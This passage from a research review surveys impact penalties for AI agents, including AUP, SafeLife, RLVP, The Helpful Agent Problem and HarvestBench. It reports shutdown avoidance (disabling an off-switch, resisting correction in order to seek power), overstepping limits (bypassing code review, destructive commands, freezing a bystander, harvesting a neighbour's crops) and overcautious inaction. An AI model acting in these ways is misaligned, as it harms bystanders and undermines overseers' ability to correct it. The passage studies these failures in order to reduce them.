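average reward(s) − (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × average over goals of [V_R(s after inaction) − V_R(s)].

The subtraction doesn't affect any decision, because the agent can't change what inaction would have led to. The second term now resembles an impact penalty whose baseline is never having acted. Unlike AUP, it lets a gain for one goal cancel a loss for another, and it weights each goal by the probability that the goal is correct.

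Those probabilities can reverse the result. In the three-state world with *γ* at 0.9, suppose the agent enters purple and the door locks. Compared with waiting at the centre, this raises the attainable value of the purple goal by 1 and lowers that of the green goal by 9.

| Chance that green is correct | Average loss in the game | Average change, ignoring signs | Entering is better than waiting if |
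|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | *p* is below 0.11 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.6 | *p* is below 0.44 |
| 5% | −0.5 (a gain) | 1.4 | always |

An AUP agent with equal weights on the two goals would behave as if the designers had no idea which colour they wanted. It would treat the locked room as a serious loss even if the designers were 95% sure they wanted purple.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real designers would find the probabilities hard to specify. They regard existing impact penalties as ways to find behaviour that is reasonably good for many sets of probabilities. They haven't proved this or derived AUP as a solution to the game.

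If the designers know so little that every state has the same average reward, the best policy in the game before the announcement is to maximise power. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that nobody can easily reach it. The game gives the agent no reason to avoid this, because the announcement arrives on schedule whatever the agent does.

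Turner and colleagues used the game to test whether AUP protects goals that aren't on its list. They trained AUP agents with 20 random auxiliary goals in two small gridworlds, Options and Damage, let them act for ten steps, and then scored them as if they had just learned a new goal. The score combined the reward for that goal during the ten steps with the goal's attainable utility at the end. They compared these agents with one trained only on the task. In Options, the side effect was pushing a box into a corner, and in Damage it was bumping into a person who walks back and forth.

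For 1,000 new random goals, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% in Options but only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was almost zero. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ. For the goal the designers would have wanted, with a reward of 1 per step at the target and −2 for the side effect, the AUP agent was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. A permanent loss of 2 per step adds up to 500 after discounting at a *γ* of 0.996, so these leads are nearly as large as the full loss from the side effect. For the reverse of that goal, the AUP agent was behind by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage, because it could still cause the side effect when asked to.

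The Damage result supports the method but weakens the usual explanation of it. The agent protected the intended goal almost completely but did no better than chance on new random goals, so success with random goals is a poor guide to how well the penalty protects the goal people have.

### The agent's options and other people's

The methods so far all use the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's. Turner chose this proxy partly for convenience, but he also reported in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that it gave better behaviour than measuring what humanity could attain. The proxy can still fail badly, for example if a robot locks people in a room and has the only key, because the robot can reverse in a moment a change that the people inside can't.

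Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a reward for the prospects of others. In the basic version, the agent completes its task and then other agents act in the world that it leaves behind. The agent has a list of possible value functions, each of which states how much reward somebody could expect from a given state, and a probability for each function. On finishing in state *s*, it receives

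α₁ × its own reward + *γ* × α₂ × the expected value of *s* to others.

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent's own reward and other agents' prospects get, respectively. If α₂ is 0, the agent is entirely selfish. The value functions can belong to one person whose goals are uncertain or to many people with different abilities, and designers can give each person a separate coefficient.

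These values describe what others will get if they behave as the agent expects, which can be less than their attainable utility. If nobody on the list is likely to use the widget machine, the agent incurs no penalty for destroying it. The list therefore needs to include goals that people might adopt later.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a small world where two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In one version, both agents act at the same time, the second follows a fixed plan, and α₁ is 1. The first agent's behaviour depends on α₂.

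| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Builds its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 and the second agent gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. If the first agent waits, it loses 8 and the second gains 8, which leaves the total unchanged and is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. In this example, very little concern for others is enough to prevent nearly all the harm.

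An agent that cares more about others can intervene more. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 each time someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the first agent takes a longer route. With a coefficient of 10, it also accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence that forces the third agent to take the longer route as well. An impact penalty would probably discourage the fence, but the considerate agent builds it because it gives preventing someone else's damage to the garden the same weight as avoiding its own.

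The result also depends on how the agent combines the interests of several people. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare three rules in an example where the first agent has to leave a doll somewhere for others to play with:

- If the agent maximises expected value, it leaves the doll closer to most of the others.
- If it maximises the lowest value on the list, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away.
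- If it counts losses but not gains, compared with the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would make things worse for one of the others.

The third rule is closest to an impact penalty, and it gives the agent no reason to build a fence for the garden's owner. Under the first rule, small gains to many people can mask a large loss to one person, just as averaging over random goals can mask the loss of the widget machine.

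Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain a realistic list of value functions, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, and the coefficients can correct this only if somebody knows how to compare the rewards. The agent may also avoid finishing its task, because it is penalized for harm to others only when it finishes. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if it doesn't discount later rewards and every step gives it a negative reward.

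### When helping one person restricts another

An assistant could avoid using value functions by giving people more options, whatever they want. Researchers often measure this with empowerment, which is high when a person's choice of actions makes a large difference to where they end up. Yang and colleagues tested what happens to a bystander when an assistant increases one user's empowerment.

Yang and colleagues' test worlds, called Disempower-Grid, contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that knows neither person's goal. In the example grids, both people get a reward for reaching the same square, which they can share, so they have no reason to compete for it. Both people are simulated and follow fixed route-planning rules while the assistant learns. The researchers trained assistants with four measures of the user's options: an estimate of empowerment, the variety of places the user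 could reach, the number of those places, and their entropy (a measure of how evenly spread the possibilities are).

The bystander lost empowerment with all four measures in all four example grids. In the first grid, boxes trap the user in a corner. The assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which blocks the bystander's way out. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to do either.

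AUP might not have prevented this. An assistant that can pull the box back within a few steps loses very little attainable utility for any of its own goals, even though the bystander can't move the box at all. In the second grid, the assistant can push boxes but not pull them, so an AUP penalty should be larger. Without a penalty, the assistant in that grid helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much.

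In the third grid, the assistant has no body and can move any box. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so more often as training went on. Nobody had rewarded it for harming the bystander, but freezing the bystander kept them out of the user's way.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 versions of the first grid with the key and the goal in different places. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from pushing the box across. The harm also occurred when the user and bystander had different goals. But all 110 versions have the same walls, narrow hallway and trapped user, so the result doesn't show how often such harm would occur elsewhere. Yang and colleagues say the harm requires some kind of bottleneck.

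Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant in those 106 layouts to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's reward fell significantly compared with an assistant that served only the user. In a layout they examined more closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

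Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve, and measuring empowerment doesn't determine that. Adding the two figures gives equal weight to each unit of the user's and the bystander's options. The assistant also has to know what actions each person can take, which becomes harder with every additional bystander.

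## What experiments show about task performance and side effects

Researchers first tested AUP in gridworlds in 2019 and in the game SafeLife in 2020. The agents were very small compared with current AI systems, but these two studies are still the main evidence on how AUP works when an agent has to learn. More recent experiments use other methods and larger systems, including language models, and most penalise harms specified in advance.

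### Five small worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues took four gridworlds from earlier papers and added one of their own, called Correction. In each world, the agent can move one square in any of four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps.

| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good |
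| Damage | Reach the goal square | Bumping into a person who walks back and forth |
| Correction | Reach the goal square | Disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt afterwards |
| Interference | Reach the goal square | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. Causing the side effect deducts 2 from its score, but the agent never observes this deduction. It therefore scores 1 for completing the task cleanly, 0 for doing nothing, and −1 for completing the task with the side effect. In Correction, the agent shuts down before it can reach the goal unless it disables the switch, so the best possible score is 0, and an agent passes by accepting shutdown.

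The standard agent has no penalty. The full AUP agent uses the stepwise baseline, counts gains as well as losses, and plans with a perfect model of the world. Four variants each change one of these features. Relative reachability is the competing impact measure.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
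| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard agent | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

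The standard agent passes Offset and Interference because it has no penalty, and only a penalty would give it a reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet.

Only the full version passed all five worlds, and its perfect model was a large advantage. The version without a model left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those values it never finished a task that ended at a goal square. No single λ would therefore have let it pass them all.

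The comparison with relative reachability mostly tests the choice of baseline and whether to count gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass in all five worlds too if it adopted AUP's choices on both. They argued for tracking goals instead of states mainly because it takes less computation. In a world with 1,000 states, relative reachability needs values for a million pairs of states, while AUP with 30 goals and five actions needs 150,000 action values in the same world.

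The experiments also varied the settings of the version without a model. In Options, the side effect returned when *λ* was too small. A low *γ* led to a large penalty for ordinary movement. Performance in Options was best at a *γ* of about 0.996 and fell as *γ* approached 1, because the auxiliary action values then took more experience to learn.

In Options, five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage the side effect, and adding more goals reduced side effects further without hurting task performance. Turner and colleagues took the small number needed as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals tend to rise and fall together. They argued that otherwise a designer would need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage the side effect.

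The agents learned this by trial and error. They acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 episodes, so in Damage they would have bumped into the person many times. The penalty shapes the agent's final policy but doesn't prevent accidents during training.

### SafeLife

SafeLife's levels are randomly generated, and they contain patterns of cells that can keep changing after the agent has moved on. No cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can ruin a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

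Green cells do not affect the task reward. The side-effect score is the distance between the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode and the arrangement that would exist if the agent had never acted. Disturbing a single green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas. Append-still has more green cells to avoid, while append-spawn adds sources that produce yellow living cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

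Most of the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. One PPO agent received only the task reward. The AUP agent also had a penalty based on its single learned auxiliary goal. A third agent, called Naive, received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. The table compares AUP with the unpenalised PPO agent, and then Naive with AUP.

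| Task | AUP's task reward | AUP's side effects | Naive compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-still-easy | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's | Less reward, both low on side effects |
| Prune-still-easy | About the same | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Append-still | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Append-spawn | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

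AUP reduced side effects in every task, but only by a quarter in prune-still-easy. It did worst on reward in append-still, where it earned less than both PPO and DQN, two standard algorithms without a penalty. It was also slower there, averaging about 780 steps per episode compared with 472 for PPO.

The Naive agent often did better than AUP on side effects because three of the four tasks contain no random sources of new cells. When the agent causes most of the changes, a penalty on changed cells is close to a penalty on the side-effect score. In the fourth task, where yellow cells appear at random, the Naive agent wandered erratically. AUP also gave the agent more freedom to work, since it penalized it little for moving a crate that it could later put back.

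The choice of auxiliary goal also affected the results. Turner and colleagues tried an auxiliary reward computed by applying a random formula to the screen, with no trained network. This version barely reduced side effects in prune-still-easy. The paper contradicts itself on append-spawn. It describes this version as doing extremely poorly, but then reports that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects.

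Each agent was trained and tested on the same eight levels. In a second experiment on append-still-easy, with newly generated levels, AUP earned 98% as much reward as PPO and caused just over half as many side effects. The reduction was much smaller than in the first experiment, so the result depends heavily on which levels are generated. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even with its worst settings, AUP caused fewer than PPO at every number tested.

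Raising the final penalty weight from the default 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. The useful range was therefore narrow. The researchers found a suitable weight by tuning on append-still-easy, where they could see the side-effect score, so a designer who can't measure side effects couldn't use the same method.

Unlike in the gridworlds, using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who couldn't explain it. But these tests still compressed the screen into a single number. Under the method described in the paper, every auxiliary reward was that number or a constant multiple of it, so the extra goals gave the agent no new information. Properly testing the effect of more goals would require auxiliary goals that differ from one another.

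### Penalties on specified harms

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 test of AUP itself in a large environment. Recent work instead adapts parts of it, as Nayebi and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* do. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also adapts it, but penalises only negative changes.

Most recent experiments on side effects penalise or score particular harms or changes, and none of those below measures changes in attainable utility. They are evidence about how much a penalty reduces task performance, but not about whether an impact measure that uses random goals can detect a harm nobody has listed.

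Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen found in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) that a penalty can even make a task easier to learn. Before their agent is given a task, it learns 16 skills, each a short routine for changing one feature of the world. Each skill earns a reward for changing its target feature and a penalty if other features end up different from how they started. The designer has to list the features, such as the agent's position and whether each plant is intact.

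The researchers tested the method in three gridworlds. In ForageWorld, the agent has to gather resources without trampling plants. In MudWorld, it can't reach the treasure without getting muddy, and it then leaves mud on clean squares until it washes in a puddle. The MudWorld task is to collect the treasure and reach a corner with fewer than five muddy squares. Only agents with the penalised skills succeeded, and they too failed when the penalty was zero. Performance generally improved as the penalty grew, but declined slightly when the penalty was too large.

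Agents were also trained with a faulty reward that ignored the trampled plants and muddy squares. Those with penalised skills still completed the intended task, while the others earned the faulty reward but did worse on the intended task. The penalty was unlikely to conflict with the intended task, which already required keeping side effects low.

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared their penalty with an earlier method that discourages skills from having different effects on non-target features. A robot arm could satisfy that earlier method by knocking over a cup of coffee with every skill, since all the skills would then affect the cup in the same way. Their penalty avoids this problem by penalising the change itself. But it measures change from the start of the skill, so in a world where more things change on their own, it could lead the agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause.

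In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) applied penalties to language models that issue commands to a computer. A program checks each command and deducts reward for destructive ones, such as those that delete a directory or drop a database. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and repeated the training five times.

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and harm penalty |
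|---|---|---|
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful actions per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty reduced harmful actions about sixfold, and the difference in success rate was within the variation between runs. The model clearly didn't achieve this reduction by doing nothing. But it failed about nine tasks in ten with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would complete fewer tasks if it avoided harmful commands.

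Li and Shi also used simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, which the models could usually solve. Models trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode, for example by changing a file without reading it first. The full method almost eliminated violations while success rates stayed high. It combined the penalty with rewards for compliance and a few examples of correct behaviour, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the improvement.

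In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein studied harm to people outside an interaction. Two language-model agents share a code repository, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns. The reviewer who is supposed to handle such requests has become unavailable. The owner can bypass the review and make the change directly as a favour. In the tasks used to test penalties, the obvious change breaks software belonging to an absent team, while a more careful change doesn't.

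The researchers tested a penalty for harmful favours with one model, GPT-6-Luna, on 200 such tasks. They also tried two kinds of feedback without a penalty. If something had broken, one listed the files edited in the previous round, and the other identified the exact edit responsible.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Requester's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or harm feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 77.5% |
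| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| List of edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Exact edit responsible | 87.0% | 20.7% | 83.5% |

These percentages imply that harmful favours fell from 68 to 34 with the penalty, while harmless ones rose from 87 to 107. The agents therefore reduced harm mainly by helping more carefully. In one task, an owner without the penalty raised a page-size limit for every user, while agents with the penalty added a separate limit for the requester.

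The penalty condition also gave the agents repeated feedback about harm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of losing points. Feedback without a penalty reduced harm about as much and increased the requester's success. In this setting, the agents seem to have needed information about the consequences more than a stronger reason to avoid them.

The reductions in these studies aren't directly comparable. SafeLife measures the distance between patterns of cells, so one large disturbance can count more than several small ones. *RLVP* counts harmful commands, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* counts favours that break at least one test. A sixfold reduction in harmful commands may prevent less damage than halving the number of broken services. The two language-model studies also rely on an automatic check to recognise the harm.

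### What an agent will pay to avoid harm

An agent may also avoid harm without a penalty. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuel language models will use to avoid killing animals. Each model directs two tractors bringing in corn. An autopilot drives them and stops when an animal, hay bale or rock blocks the way. The model can then drive over the obstacle, swerve around it, or take a longer route that avoids the pasture.

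Driving over an animal or hay bale uses no fuel, while hitting a rock uses 10 units. About 22% of swerves use no fuel, 73% use 2 units and the rest use more. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of earlier encounters.

Nine models each played 30 shifts with instructions saying they would be scored on corn delivered, teamwork and morality. The instructions didn't define morality or mention animals. The researchers repeated the test without the references to morality. The crop figures below are averages per shift from the version that mentioned morality. The crew had six crops of its own, and a neighbour had five.

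| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned | Own crops | Neighbour's crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | No comparable run | 2.9 | 1.9 |
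| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.3 | 4.3 |

Every model avoided almost all the rocks, so even those that drove over most animals could account for the prices and steer around an obstacle. Sparing animals didn't clearly reduce the harvest. GPT-4o mini collected the most corn, 9.6 crops per shift including the neighbour's, but Claude Haiku 4.5 collected 9.3 while driving over only 4.5% of the animals it met.

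Brazilek and colleagues also varied how many units an agent lost by swerving. An agent with a fixed penalty weight would swerve whenever the loss was below its break-even point and never when it was above. Claude Sonnet 5 changed more gradually. The share of animals it drove over rose from 17% when swerving lost it 1 unit to 38.7% when swerving lost it 8. GPT-5.6 Terra's share rose by about 4 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini's showed no clear change. Some models drove over animals even when swerving lost them nothing, which no positive penalty weight would explain.

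These amounts are measured in fuel, which didn't count towards the score. The tractors never ran out, so a model that gave up 8 units may have done no worse at its assigned task. Measuring the effect on task performance would require making fuel scarce enough that a swerve could mean delivering less corn.

The results also depended heavily on the instructions and settings. Turning off reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with morality scored. Removing four lines about how to operate the tractor lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. A tradeoff measured this way therefore describes a model in a particular setup and may not carry over to another.

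When the researchers told two of the models that their treatment of animals would affect the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of them. The general instruction about morality made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from the neighbour. The tractor stops and presents a choice before it hits an animal, and the models avoided that harm. Nothing interrupts the tractor in the neighbour's field, where the models had to notice the harm themselves and overlooked it.

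### Real tradeoffs and failed training

If an agent with an impact penalty earns less task reward, it may be because even a perfect learner would have to give up some reward to avoid harm. Alternatively, the agent may have failed to learn a policy that is both safe and successful. It matters which explanation is right because designers can fix poor training without accepting more harm.

The 2019 gridworlds were small enough for agents to learn good policies reliably, but agents lost little reward by taking a safe route. With *γ* at 0.996, each extra step reduced the value of reaching the goal by only 0.4%. Only Correction had a severe conflict between safety and the task, because an agent that accepted shutdown had to abandon the task.

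The SafeLife results are harder to interpret. AUP's reward of 111% in append-spawn suggests that the PPO agent hadn't found the best policy for its own reward, since adding a penalty can't raise the best reward available. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards the task as it learned. AUP's lower reward in append-still could also be a result of training, because the agent spent 1.1 million of its 6 million steps preparing the auxiliary goal and had fewer steps left to practise the task.

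Penalties can also cause training to fail by leading the model to do nothing, even though a successful attempt without violations would score higher. The algorithm that Li and Shi used compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same outcome reward and differ only in their penalties, so an attempt in which the model did nothing scores best.

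One set of experiments tested several combinations of rewards on a 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving model. With only a penalty for errors, the success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, as expected, since doing nothing avoids every penalty. When credit for good steps was added, two runs still collapsed but the third reached a perfect success rate. These three runs used identical rewards, so the two collapses were failures of training rather than an inevitable result of the penalty.

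A less extreme case comes from simulated airline customer service, where Li and Shi penalised actions that broke the airline's policy, such as changing a basic-economy booking. Average training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the penalty, and from 0.09 to 0.50 for a model trained only on outcomes. Breaking these rules tends to make the task fail anyway, so obeying them shouldn't lower the best possible result. The gap therefore probably comes from training as well.

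The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* reduced the requester's success by 7 percentage points, although every task had a safe solution. Some of this loss came from excessive caution. In one task, the owner without the penalty added a setting that stored the requester's records for longer and harmed nobody. With the penalty, the owner approved the same change but never made it.

A stricter rule in the same study did create a tradeoff. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required, this eliminated favours and the harm they caused. But the requester's success fell from 86% to zero, because it couldn't finish without a change to the owner's file and there was no reviewer to approve one. In a separate comparison, keeping the reviewer available also eliminated favours and raised the requester's success from 54% to 93%. The agents had been trading safety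 against success largely because they had no safe way to get the work done.
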